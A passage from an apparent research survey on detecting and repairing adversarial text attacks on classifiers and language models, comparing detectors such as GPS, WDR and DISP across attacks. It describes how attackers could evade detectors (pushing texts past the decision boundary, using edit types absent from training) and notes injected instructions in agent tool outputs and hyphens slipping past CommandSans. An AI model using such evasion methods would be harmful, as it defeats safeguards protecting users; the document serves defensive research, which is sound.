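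## Tests on attacks the detector has not seen

To test a detector under attack shift, researchers train it on attack A and run it on attack B. The result means little unless they also train the same detector on B, because some attacks are easier to detect than others. The cost of not having seen B is

gap(A → B) = score(train on B, test on B) − score(train on A, test on B).

GPS, the detector by Tuck and Verma, had an F1 of 0.875 on TextFooler after training on BERT-Attack, about three points below the 0.904 it reached after training on TextFooler itself. The detector trained on BERT-Attack scored lower on BERT-Attack, at 0.844, because TextFooler is easier for GPS to detect. Comparing 0.875 with 0.844 would therefore hide the drop on the unseen attack.

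An average over several attacks can also mislead, since an attacker is free to choose whichever attack the detector handles worst. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, therefore define two measures for classifiers of hate speech, rumours and extremist content. If P(D, a) is the performance of detector D against attack a, they take

- the worst case, min P(D, a) over all attacks a;
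- the average, the expected value of P(D, a) over the same attacks.

Both definitions work equally well for perturbation detectors. An experiment can use only a few attacks, but "all attacks" includes those that nobody has invented yet. Adding an attack to the test can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the measured worst-case performance is at best an upper limit on the true worst-case performance.

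### How GPS turns masking into a verdict

GPS ranks the words of a text, masks the top ones and measures how the victim model's internal representation changes:

1. For each subword, it computes the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to that subword's embedding and takes the gradient's length. A word's importance is the sum of these lengths over its subwords.
2. It masks the 20 most important words one at a time. The text's embedding e is the average of the victim's final-layer vectors, and the sensitivity of word k is s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k), where e_k is the embedding with word k masked. A sensitivity of 0 means that masking left the embedding's direction unchanged.
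3. It lists the importance and sensitivity of every word in the order of the text, with zeros for the words it did not mask. A BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence in both directions, turns this list into one verdict.

Only the BiLSTM needs training. Its training set contains equal numbers of attacked and clean texts. Each text needs a label, but individual tokens do not.

In Tuck and Verma's example, an attack changes "awful" to "terrible" in "The film was severely awful." Masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.014 for "awful" in the original sentence. The unaltered words "film" and "severely" score 0.010 and 0.012 in the attacked sentence.

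The same doubling appears in the averages over all their experiments, 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones. The doubling hardly depends on which words GPS masks. With 20 words picked at random, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013, although most of those words must have been unaltered. An attack seems to make the whole text's embedding less stable, so masking even an unaltered word moves it further than in a clean text. This helps to detect whether a text has been attacked, but not to find the altered words.

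### Three detectors and three attacks

Tuck and Verma tested attack shift on Yelp and IMDb reviews and ran two other input-level detectors for comparison. *TextShield* (2023) presents a detector based on saliency, a measure of how strongly each word affects the victim's output. Its code was unavailable, so Tuck and Verma reimplemented it from the description. The original might do better or worse than their version. The other detector measures sharpness, which is how steeply the victim's loss can rise near the input.

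The table gives the F1 score for each pair of training and test attacks. The figure in brackets is the difference from the score of the same detector trained on the test attack.

| Training → test | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler → DeepWordBug | 0.915 (−0.028) | 0.799 (−0.032) | 0.836 (+0.001) |
| BERT-Attack → DeepWordBug | 0.862 (−0.081) | 0.815 (−0.016) | 0.836 (+0.001) |
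| DeepWordBug → TextFooler | 0.875 (−0.029) | 0.816 (−0.025) | 0.829 (0) |
| BERT-Attack → TextFooler | 0.875 (−0.029) | 0.855 (+0.014) | 0.829 (0) |
| TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 0.839 (−0.005) | 0.794 (−0.013) | 0.839 (0) |
| DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 0.649 (−0.195) | 0.729 (−0.078) | 0.839 (0) |

Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since the test sets hold 1,000 texts for each combination of dataset, victim and attack. GPS loses three points or less in four of the six pairs, but it loses almost 20 going from DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack. If half the test texts were attacked and F1 was calculated for the attacked texts, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667, slightly more than GPS scores on that pair.

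A BiLSTM trained on BERT-Attack reaches 0.844 with the same importance and sensitivity scores, so the scores did not cause this failure. The pattern that the BiLSTM had learned from misspellings did not carry over. A different threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but Tuck and Verma give no AUC for these tests, so we can't tell.

The sharpness detector gets the same score on a given attack whichever attack it was set up on. It compares a single number with a fixed threshold, so the training attack probably changes little in the detector. It does much worse when it is set up on one dataset and tested on another. Its F1 on IMDb was 0.886 when it was set up on IMDb, but 0.755 when it was set up on Yelp. GPS lost only two points in the same test.

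The two measures by Chai and colleagues give the following averages and worst cases for these figures over the three attacks, including the one used for training.

| Trained on | GPS average | GPS worst | TextShield average | TextShield worst | Sharpness average | Sharpness worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.886 | 0.839 | 0.811 | 0.794 | 0.835 | 0.829 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.860 | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.835 | 0.829 |
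| DeepWordBug | 0.822 | 0.649 | 0.792 | 0.729 | 0.834 | 0.829 |

GPS scored highest on its own training attack when it was trained on DeepWordBug (0.943), but that version also had by far the lowest worst-case score. A developer who tested each version only on its training attack would have picked the wrong one.

### Do weak attacks teach little about strong ones?

Tuck and Verma explain the failure by arguing that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks and that a detector trained on a weak attack is bound to struggle with a stronger one. "Weak" here means easy to detect, not ineffective against victim models. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 1.5 million attacked texts, reports that DeepWordBug succeeded in 74% to 99% of attempts, depending on the dataset.

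The results for GPS do not consistently support attack strength as the main cause of the drop. If it were, the drop should always be larger when moving from an easier attack to a harder one than when moving back. For GPS, DeepWordBug is the easiest attack, followed by TextFooler and then BERT-Attack. Only the pair of DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack clearly fits, with a drop of 19.5 points when moving to the harder attack and 8.1 when moving back. Between DeepWordBug and TextFooler, the drops are nearly equal, at 2.9 and 2.8 points. Between TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the drop is smaller when moving to the harder attack, at 0.5 points compared with 2.9 in the other direction.

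TextShield's results fit the explanation even less well. TextShield loses 7.8 points on BERT-Attack after training on DeepWordBug and 1.3 after training on TextFooler. If the explanation were right, training on DeepWordBug would work at least as well, because DeepWordBug is slightly harder for TextShield than TextFooler is.

The kind of edit seems to matter more, possibly because of how edited words split into subwords. GPS adds up gradients over a word's subwords, so a misspelling can score as important merely because it splits into several pieces. A BiLSTM trained on DeepWordBug could learn to detect such words. TextFooler's rarer synonyms often split as well, while BERT-Attack's substitutes come from BERT's own predictions and are more often common, unbroken words. This would explain why training on DeepWordBug helps with TextFooler but not with BERT-Attack. Averaging the gradients instead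 of adding them would be an easy check, but Tuck and Verma did not try it. Three attacks, only one of which edits characters, are too few to settle the matter.

### Recognising an attack without locating it

Tuck and Verma scored word rankings higher the nearer the altered words came to the top. Higher scores were clearly linked to better detection for BERT-Attack, but not for DeepWordBug. For TextFooler, the link was somewhat weaker than for BERT-Attack, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The correlation also varied by dataset: it was 0.90 on AG News, 0.72 on Yelp and 0.26 on IMDb, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

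GPS's results against DeepWordBug on IMDb are the clearest sign that it can detect an attack without locating the altered words. It classified 93% to 94% of texts correctly when it masked 20 random words, compared with 96% to 97% when it masked the most important ones. Twenty words are less than a tenth of an average IMDb review, so most of the random masks must have missed the misspellings.

An F1 of 0.915 on DeepWordBug after training on TextFooler is therefore no evidence that GPS would find the misspelt words. On Yelp, the top 20 words in its gradient ranking did include over 80% of the altered words in texts with only one to six altered words. But if five of the 20 are altered, masking or repairing all 20 would also affect 15 clean words.

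### Deleting words and watching the victim

WDR, the detector that deletes each word in turn, comes from Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*. It replaces a word xᵢ with a marker for an unknown word and computes

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y* − max f(x without xᵢ)_y, over all classes y other than y*.

Here y* is the class the victim predicts for the full text, and f gives the victim's scores before they become probabilities. A negative value means removing the word changes the prediction.

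In one example, an attack on a hostile film review changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke". Removing "tough" gives a WDR of −3.64 and removing "silly" gives −2.75, while removing the unaltered "absolutely" gives 0.79. In the original review, even removing "worst" leaves the prediction unchanged, with a WDR of 3.43. The detector sorts the scores of all the words and passes them to a classifier made of decision trees. Sorting discards which word had which score, so the detector classifies only the text as a whole.

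Mosca and colleagues trained one detector on IMDb and one on AG News, using only PWWS attacks on a small version of BERT. They tested both without retraining on three other attacks, including a genetic attack called IGA. FGWS, the word-frequency detector, also had its threshold tuned on PWWS. All figures are percentages, and recall is the share of attacked texts that WDR caught.

| Attack | WDR F1, IMDb | WDR recall, IMDb | FGWS F1, IMDb | WDR F1, AG News | WDR recall, AG News | FGWS F1, AG News |
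|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (seen) | 92.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 89.5 |
| TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 87.0 |
| IGA | 88.5 | 95.5 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 93.6 | 68.6 |
| BAE | 88.0 | 96.3 | 65.6 | 86.4 | 94.5 | 55.8 |

WDR caught about the same share of attacked texts on IGA and BAE as on PWWS, but its F1 was four to seven points lower, so it must have flagged more clean texts by mistake. Half of each test set was clean, so F1 averaged over the two classes is close to their average recall. On that approximation, WDR wrongly flagged about 10% of clean IMDb reviews in the PWWS test and 20% in the BAE test.

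A new attack cannot change the false-positive rate on the same clean texts, so the clean texts must have differed. Perhaps the clean half of each test consisted of the original versions of the attacked texts. If BAE mostly succeeds on reviews that the victim model already classified with low confidence, WDR would be more likely to flag the originals of those reviews, because deleting one unaltered word from them can also change the prediction. Part of the apparent drop in performance on the new attack would then come from the choice of reviews.

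Very short texts cause a similar problem. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the detector trained on IMDb had an F1 of 74.1% for PWWS and 68.5% for BAE. A short review may express its opinion in only one or two words, and the victim model's output changes sharply when WDR deletes them.

Mosca and colleagues did not train WDR on TextFooler, IGA or BAE, so nobody can calculate the gap between its performance with and without training on these attacks. All three substitute words, as does the attack used for training. Mosca and colleagues designed WDR for word substitutions and only suggest that the idea might extend to misspellings.

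*Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) presents a related detector that represents each text by the Shapley values of its words. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the victim model's output when it is added to different subsets of the other words. Huber, Kühn and colleagues trained and tested the detector only on the PWWS attack and left other attacks to future work.

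Huber and colleagues also tested detectors on datasets they were not trained on, with mixed results. The best F1 on IMDb was 0.96 after training on IMDb, 0.71 after training on Yelp and 0.42 after training on SST-2. When they plotted the Shapley values of AG News texts on a two-dimensional map, most attacked texts fell into one cluster whatever their topic. The cluster could reflect a trace common to many attacks or one specific to PWWS.

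### Each attack leaves its own traces

A detector trained on one attack can fail on another only if the two leave different traces, and TCAB shows that they do. Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attack programs against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six datasets of sentiment and abusive language, and kept every altered text that the target model misclassified. They then trained classifiers to identify which attack, if any, had produced a text. There were twelve possible labels, eleven for attacks (two of the programs were versions of TextBugger and counted as one) and one for clean text, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. For attacks on RoBERTa, the best classifier was right 57% of the time on Wikipedia comments and 80% on tweets about climate change.

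The same kind of classifier separated attacked texts from clean ones with 90.5% to 97.3% accuracy. But its training data included all eleven attacks, so it may have learned a separate trace for each attack instead of one they share.

Some of the traces an attack leaves depend more on the software used to run it than on the attack itself. Asthana and colleagues ran attacks with two toolkits, OpenAttack and TextAttack. Each of the four OpenAttack attacks changed more words than any of the TextAttack ones, even though both groups included TextBugger. Two attacks from the same toolkit may therefore resemble each other more than two implementations by unrelated attackers would. Tuck and Verma used TextAttack for TextFooler and DeepWordBug but took BERT-Attack from another source. That difference is unlikely to explain GPS's failure on BERT-Attack, since training on TextFooler, which also came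 from TextAttack, prepared GPS well for it.

TCAB also defines a localisation task, in which a model labels each token as perturbed or not, and its data would let a developer leave a whole family of attacks out of training. No published experiment appears to have done this for character edits and word substitutions, for example by training a token-level detector without character edits and then reporting its precision and recall on misspelt tokens. DISP and the token classifier by Xie and colleagues were tested on new datasets, but with familiar attacks. RTD-Guard was tested on several word-substitution attacks, but the tests did not score how well it located the edits.

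An experiment that leaves one attack family out of training should keep all the attacked versions of a text in the same split, as Asthana and colleagues do, so that the detector can't benefit from having seen the original in training. It should also use the same clean texts for every attack, or a change in false alarms will look like a change in detection. Researchers would then need to train the detector a second time with the missing family included, to measure how much leaving it out worsened the results.

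### Indirect evidence from hardened classifiers

Two studies left some kinds of edit out of training, but they tested toxicity and spam classifiers that had been trained on altered texts to make them harder to fool. These classifiers don't detect whether someone has altered a text, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors.

In *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on toxic and harmless comments altered in one way and tested it on comments altered in nine ways. They altered the harmless comments as well so that the classifier could not treat an alteration as a sign of toxicity. The table gives the percentage accuracy for six of the nine; guessing would score 50%.

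| Trained on | Inserted symbols | Repeated letters | Swapped letters | Removed letters | Look-alikes | Distracting words in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 81.2 | 74.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 72.3 | 50.0 |
| Repeated letters | 50.0 | 83.9 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Swapped letters | 52.0 | 51.1 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Removed letters | 79.5 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 84.9 | 72.0 | 50.1 |
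| Look-alikes | 53.7 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 81.0 | 50.0 |
| Distracting words in front | 50.8 | 58.4 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 90.8 |

Training on character edits did not help the classifier detect a row of distracting words in front of the comment. More surprisingly, it often did not help with other character edits either. A classifier trained on repeated letters was no better than guessing on every other attack. Training on removed letters carried over best, with about 80% accuracy on inserted symbols and swapped letters, but training on inserted symbols gave much lower accuracy on removed letters.

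The other study seems to contradict this. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) hardened a BERT spam filter with only two kinds of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters, and compared it with a filter hardened with every kind in the study. On five visible edits not used to harden it, such as added spaces and swapped letters, the first filter came within 2.3 percentage points of the second. On look-alike characters from other alphabets, the first recognised 79.7% of spam messages and the second 99.5%. Salman and colleagues conclude that hardening carries over to other edits in the same family but not to a family that works differently.

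The small gaps are weaker evidence than they appear. Before any hardening, the filter already recognised 94% to 97% of messages with the five visible edits, so hardening could add little. It recognised only 41.3% of messages with look-alike characters. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, kept only altered comments that had fooled a toxicity classifier, which left much more room for failure. Their results are the better guide to how far training on one character edit helps with another.

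Neither result directly implies that a detector would perform worse. Look-alike characters are hard for a spam filter because its tokenizer splits the altered words into unfamiliar pieces. A detector only has to notice the alteration, and a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is a very clear sign of one.

### What successful attacks leave out

Tuck and Verma kept only attacks that fooled the victim, as did Asthana and colleagues. This can hide a difference in detection rate between attacks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, and that attack A fools the victim on 80 of 100 texts and attack B on 40 of 100. A test on successful attacks only would give a detection rate of 90% for both. On all 100 altered texts, the detector would catch 78% for A and 54% for B.

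The selection also means that the texts differ from attack to attack. In TCAB, it was rare for more than three of the twelve attacks to succeed on the same IMDb review, whereas all twelve often succeeded on the same comment from a news site. Comparing two attacks on IMDb therefore largely means comparing two different sets of reviews.

An attack can count as successful even when the victim model's answer is correct. One of the attacks in TCAB changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the victim model correctly changed its answer from negative to positive. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 attacked texts. The original label still applied to 48% to 52% of the texts in the three sentiment datasets and to about 81% in the three datasets of abusive language. A neutral rating usually counted as a sign that the original label no longer applied,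 so some of the remaining texts had become unclear rather than taken on the opposite label.

On sentiment text, where researchers have tested most detectors, about half of the attacks may have changed what the text means to a reader. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because a substitution that garbles a sentence is easy to spot, but one that produces ordinary English, such as "the acting is enthusiastic", leaves nothing for a detector to find.

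### Attacks that don't stop at the boundary

Most attacks stop as soon as the predicted class flips, which leaves the text just across the victim model's decision boundary. GPS, WDR and RTD-Guard all change the text slightly and measure how the victim's output changes, so they may partly be detecting how close the text is to the boundary rather than the edits themselves. That would explain why they carry over so well between attacks that choose words differently but stop at the same point.

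An attacker can easily drop the rule. Suppose a victim model scores "positive" 4 points above "negative" for a clean review, each altered word moves that gap 3 points towards "negative", and deleting an altered word cancels its effect.

| Altered words | Lead of "positive" | Lead after deleting one altered word | WDR of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −8 | −5 | +5 |

When an attack alters two words, deleting either one restores the right answer, and the detector can recognise the attack from the negative WDR. If the attack alters four words, no single deletion changes the answer, and the scores look like those of a clean text that the victim model classifies with high confidence.

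*ADDMU* (2022) tests such far-boundary attacks, reports that earlier detectors do poorly on them, and proposes a detector for both kinds. The detector combines estimates of model uncertainty and data uncertainty, both of which should be high for attacked texts. To estimate model uncertainty, it runs the victim model on the same text many times with random parts of the network switched off (dropout) and measures how much the class probabilities vary between runs.

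Pushing a text further past the decision boundary usually takes more edits, which gives a detector that judges how well each word fits its context more to find. It is also harder to do if the attacker wants the edits to be hard to notice. TF-adj, the stricter version of TextFooler, makes less noticeable edits, and RTD-Guard detected its attacks far better than perplexity did.

### Attackers who know the detector

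An attacker who knows about a detector can query it along with the victim model while searching for an altered text, and discard every candidate that the detector flags. An attacker without access to the detector may be able to use a copy instead, since the code for GPS, WDR and the Shapley-value detector is public.

None of the tests of these three detectors used attacks designed to evade the detector. Mosca and colleagues made detector-aware attacks a priority for later work and suggested that one against WDR might avoid relying on a few words with a large effect. The four-word attack in the example above avoids this reliance.

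The same approach might also work against GPS, since its design assumes that attacked texts lie near the boundary. An attacker could also favour edits of a kind missing from GPS's training data, for example by using BERT-Attack against a version trained on DeepWordBug.

Das and colleagues ran the closest thing to a detector-aware test at the token level, in which human attackers could see what CommandSans had removed and try again. Few of their attacks succeeded, but hyphens got past CommandSans, and this kind of character edit was not in its training data.

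## What happens after a token is flagged

After flagging a token, a system can reject the whole text, delete or mask the token, or repair it. A wrong flag causes different harm in each case.

### What a wrong flag costs

If a system rejects every text that contains a flagged token, one wrong flag is enough to reject a clean text. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean tokens and its errors are independent, the system would reject 93% of clean 262-token reviews, as calculated earlier. If it deleted the flagged tokens instead, it would keep every review and remove two or three tokens from each on average.

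Rejecting a flagged input can cause harm even when the flag is right. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, point out that an attacker can send altered texts just to make a service refuse them. On Agent Security Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, Das and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4o with injected instructions in the tool outputs. The agent completed 69% of its tasks without a defence, 70% when CommandSans deleted the flagged tokens, and none with a detector that stops the agent. Anyone who can plant a suspicious sentence where an agent with such a detector will read it could therefore shut the agent down.

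Zhong and colleagues note that defences that neutralise an injection without detecting it can't warn the user about the attack. A token-level detector can delete the flagged tokens and also raise an alarm.

Deletion suits injected instructions, because the document was complete without them. Deleting a substituted word, however, leaves a gap in the sentence, which Zhou and colleagues argue makes the victim model less accurate. If the flag was wrong, deletion and masking both remove a clean word, which hardly matters for "the" but may matter a lot for "best".

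Repair keeps the sentence whole, but a wrong flag then replaces a correct word with a guess. When the detector in *TextShield* classifies a text as attacked, the repair step replaces the words that most influence the victim model's prediction with their most frequent synonyms. The influence cut-off lies between the lowest and highest values in the text, so every false alarm makes at least the most influential word a candidate for replacement.

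### When a neutral word works better than a guess

A system can also replace a doubtful word with one that carries no information. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a small network in front of a BERT sentiment classifier to recognise misspelt words. The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it could not identify a word, the system could pass the word on unchanged, replace it with "a", or use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary.

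The attacker in this test tried every allowed one-character edit until one fooled the classifier. The table gives, as percentages, the classifier's accuracy under this attack and the share of words each system got wrong in a separate test with misspellings throughout the text.

| Treatment of unidentified words | Words wrong after correction | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 45.8 |
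| Pass on unchanged | 10.2 | 68.0 |
| Second recogniser | 6.9 | 73.0 |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6 | 75.0 |

The neutral word gave the highest accuracy under attack even though it left the most words wrong. Pruthi and colleagues explain that it lets an attacker produce fewer different inputs to the classifier, which makes finding a harmful one less likely. For every 100 ways of altering a word, the classifier received about 30 different inputs when unidentified words passed through, 15 with the second recogniser and 11 with the neutral word.

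Replacing flagged tokens with a neutral word does more harm when names matter. In a task that involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the neutral word replaced some correctly spelt names, and accuracy fell by five points even without an attack.

### How DISP chooses a replacement

DISP's repair step rests on an assumption that Zhou and colleagues state openly: a word similar in meaning to the original is enough for the victim model to predict correctly. A second BERT model, the embedding estimator, therefore predicts the embedding of the missing word instead of the word itself:

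1. For a flagged token at position i, DISP takes the two tokens on either side and puts a mask in the middle.
2. BERT turns the masked position into a vector Tᵢ of 768 numbers, which depends on the four neighbours.
3. A 768 × 300 matrix of weights, W, converts this vector into an estimated embedding of 300 numbers, eᵢ = TᵢW.
4. DISP searches a published collection of word embeddings for the one nearest to eᵢ and puts that word in place of the flagged token.

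To find the word whose embedding is nearest to eᵢ, DISP links nearby embeddings in a layered graph and follows the links towards eᵢ. The search time grows with log n, where n is the number of embeddings in the collection, whereas comparing eᵢ with every embedding would take time proportional to n. The search is approximate and may occasionally miss the nearest word.

Training the estimator requires no examples of attacks. A five-token window slides over ordinary text, and training minimises the squared distance between the estimate and the embedding of the word in the middle. This pushes the estimate towards the average embedding of the words that could fill the gap. In "moviemaking at its best", "worst" would also fit, and its embedding is probably close to that of "best". The four neighbouring tokens may not be enough to determine which word the reviewer meant.

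The estimator also doesn't receive the flagged token as input, so it can't use the letters of a misspelling. It replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", which preserved the praise. But in "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", it replaced the last word with "that", which removed the only opinion in the sentence. In a third example, which had three misspellings close together, it replaced "funtny" with "silly", and the victim model classified a positive sentence as negative.

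### Missed tokens and poor repairs

The table gives the victim model's percentage accuracy on SST-2 under attack. Its accuracy on clean text was 92.3%. In the "true originals" column, DISP's discriminator flagged the tokens, but Zhou and colleagues filled in the original words. In the last column, DISP ran on text that the spelling corrector had already processed.

| Edit | No defence | Corrector | DISP | DISP, true originals | Corrector, then DISP |
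|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted character | 65.0 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 |
| Deleted character | 65.4 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Swapped characters | 67.7 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 90.6 |
| Random word | 53.9 | 59.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| Embedding neighbour | 65.6 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 63.5 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 85.0 |

DISP recovers 17 of the 29 points lost to the attacks. The test with true originals separates the remaining loss into two parts. With perfect replacements, a wrongly flagged clean token stays as it was, so the gap between 84.3% and 92.3% must come from tokens that the discriminator missed. The gap between 80.8% and 84.3% comes from poor repair, including clean words that DISP overwrote. The next table gives both losses in percentage points.

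| Edit | Lost to missed tokens | Lost to poor repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted character | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Deleted character | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Swapped characters | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Random word | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| Embedding neighbour | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| Average | 8.0 | 3.5 |

For word substitutions, better detection would help far more than better repair. For misspellings, the two matter about equally.

The losses from missed tokens are roughly what we would expect from DISP's recall. DISP missed 35% of random words, and random words lowered the undefended victim's score by 38.5 points, so the misses should lower it by about 13.5 points. The actual loss was 12.6 points. For inserted characters, the same calculation gives 3.1 points, less than the actual 4.6. This may be because DISP tends to miss misspellings that form real words, such as "beast", and because these mislead the victim more than nonsense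 words do.

Running the spelling corrector first gives a higher average than perfect replacements, because the corrector also fixes misspellings that the discriminator would have missed. Nearly all the benefit is on character edits.

On IMDb, the attacks cut accuracy from 94.3% to 85.7%, and DISP raised it to 93.1%. The spelling corrector raised it only to 87.8%, and adding the corrector to DISP lowered DISP's result to 90.9%. Zhou and colleagues did not run the test with true originals on IMDb, so the remaining loss can't be divided in the same way.

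This recovery is surprisingly large given how few perturbed tokens DISP finds in IMDb reviews. It caught only 21% of embedding neighbours, yet it regained 7.3 of the 8.2 points lost to them. Zhou and colleagues credit the richer context of long reviews, but the estimator uses only five tokens however long the review is. DISP may be better at finding the substitutions that changed the victim model's answer. Or an attacked review may be so close to the decision boundary that replacing almost any word can restore the original answer. In this test, about four fifths of the tokens DISP replaced were clean.

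### Repairing the label without finding the tokens

Dong and colleagues' method compares two classifiers trained for the same task rather than looking for altered tokens. It treats a text as attacked if the classifiers' labels differ or their probabilities are too far apart. It then generates slightly reworded versions of the text, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. It uses a statistical test to determine when enough of these versions agree on a label, and one of them becomes the repaired text.

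This restored the correct label for about 80% of attacked texts when the models under attack were older kinds of neural network. It works because the model outputs one of a few labels, so many different wordings can restore the correct one.

Imperfect replacements matter more when a task depends on the form of a sentence. Zhou and colleagues also tested DISP on CoLA, where a classifier judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. A single edit cut accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. Part of the original drop may not be due to classifier mistakes, since a sentence that now ends "at its bets" may have become unacceptable.

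### Typing errors in reasoning problems

Arithmetic problems depend on exact details more than film reviews do. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). In the main tests, they altered 10% of the words in each prompt. The alterations included keyboard errors, which replace a character with one from a neighbouring key, and swaps, which exchange two adjacent characters. They chose the words at random, so the results measure the average damage from typing errors, which is probably less than an attacker could cause.

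Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the clean GSM8K problems, 70.6% of those with keyboard errors and 56.9% of those with swaps. Adding filler such as "um" left accuracy at 84.0%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy, and lost more with reasoning switched on. The figures below are average accuracy percentages over the four benchmarks, with 100 examples from each and the loss in brackets.

| GPT-5.4 | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swaps |
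|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 (−9.3) | 85.8 (−5.0) |
| With reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 (−14.7) | 81.8 (−8.7) |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse, but the evidence is fairly thin. Most of the extra loss from keyboard errors comes from HellaSwag, where the model lost 23 points with reasoning and 6 without. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss, from 16 points to 8. It is safer to conclude only that reasoning did not protect the model. On GSM8K, swaps lowered its score by 15 points without reasoning and 23 with it.

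Larger models are not reliably safe either. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models and found noticeable losses in both small and large ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost one point on GSM8K to keyboard errors but 13 to swaps.

### Detecting words by how they split

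Tokenizers often split misspelled words into more pieces than correctly spelled ones. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard errors increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues divided the number of subwords in each word by its number of characters and flagged words with an unusually high ratio. This method needs no clean copy of the text and no examples of attacks, although they tuned the threshold on separate data. On its own, the ratio detected corrupted words with an F1 of 0.70 to 0.75.

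The full detector also uses word rarity and surprisal, both described earlier. Flagging a word when most signals agree raised F1 to between 0.77 and 0.81. These tests covered only swaps.

Fragmentation is a better sign that a word is corrupted than of how much harm the corruption does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that it is the main cause of the accuracy losses, and in their data it was the strongest single predictor of a correct answer turning wrong. But errors imitating a scanner's misreadings split words even more than swaps did, and they harmed the 70-billion-parameter Llama model less. It solved 95% of clean GSM8K problems, 91% of those with scanner-style errors and 79% of those with swaps.

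Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a further check in *Broken Tokens?* by splitting correctly spelt text into unusual tokens. Splitting the entire prompt at random lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 11.7 points. In the study by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, keyboard errors lowered the same model's score by 18 points and swaps by 28, although these affected only a tenth of the words. The comparison is rough because the prompts and clean scores differed between the two studies, but unfamiliar tokens probably do not explain the whole loss from misspellings, which also remove information about what the writer meant.

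### Why good detection did not restore accuracy

To repair a flagged word, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues looked for vocabulary words that differ from it by at most two single-character edits and chose the most frequent one. A more cautious version allowed only one edit and left the word alone if it found no candidate. The first version correctly restored 67% of corrupted words, and the second restored 70%.

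They also report a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%, which is apparently the share of flagged words that were clean. It can't be the share of clean words that were flagged, because with a tenth of the words corrupted, wrongly flagging 22% of the clean ones would limit the F1 to about 0.5.

The repairs did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight pairings of four models with GSM8K and BoolQ, and they significantly reduced it in one. This failure looks somewhat worse than it is, because each pairing had only 100 examples, too few for a gain of a few points to be significant. Swaps had lowered accuracy on BoolQ by only 4 to 10 points, so even a complete repair would have been hard to confirm there. But on GSM8K, three of the four models had lost more than 20 points, so a good repair should have been detectable.

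Restoring two thirds of the corrupted words still leaves errors in most problems. If a problem has five corrupted words and each independently has a 67% chance of correct repair, the chance of restoring all five is about 14%. A wrong repair can also be worse than the misspelling. The model may infer the intended word from "porblem", but when the replacement is a correctly spelt wrong word, its spelling gives no sign of an error.

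Asking a language model to correct the prompt had mixed results. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its own prompts, it recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on GSM8K. On BoolQ, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the rewriting changed the content of the passages the questions were about. A 70-billion-parameter model did not do this damage but helped in only one of four tests.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also tested ideal repair by replacing the tokens of every corrupted word with those of the original word. All four models necessarily returned to their clean accuracy, since each was again reading the clean prompt. The test doesn't show whether a real repair method can come close to this result.

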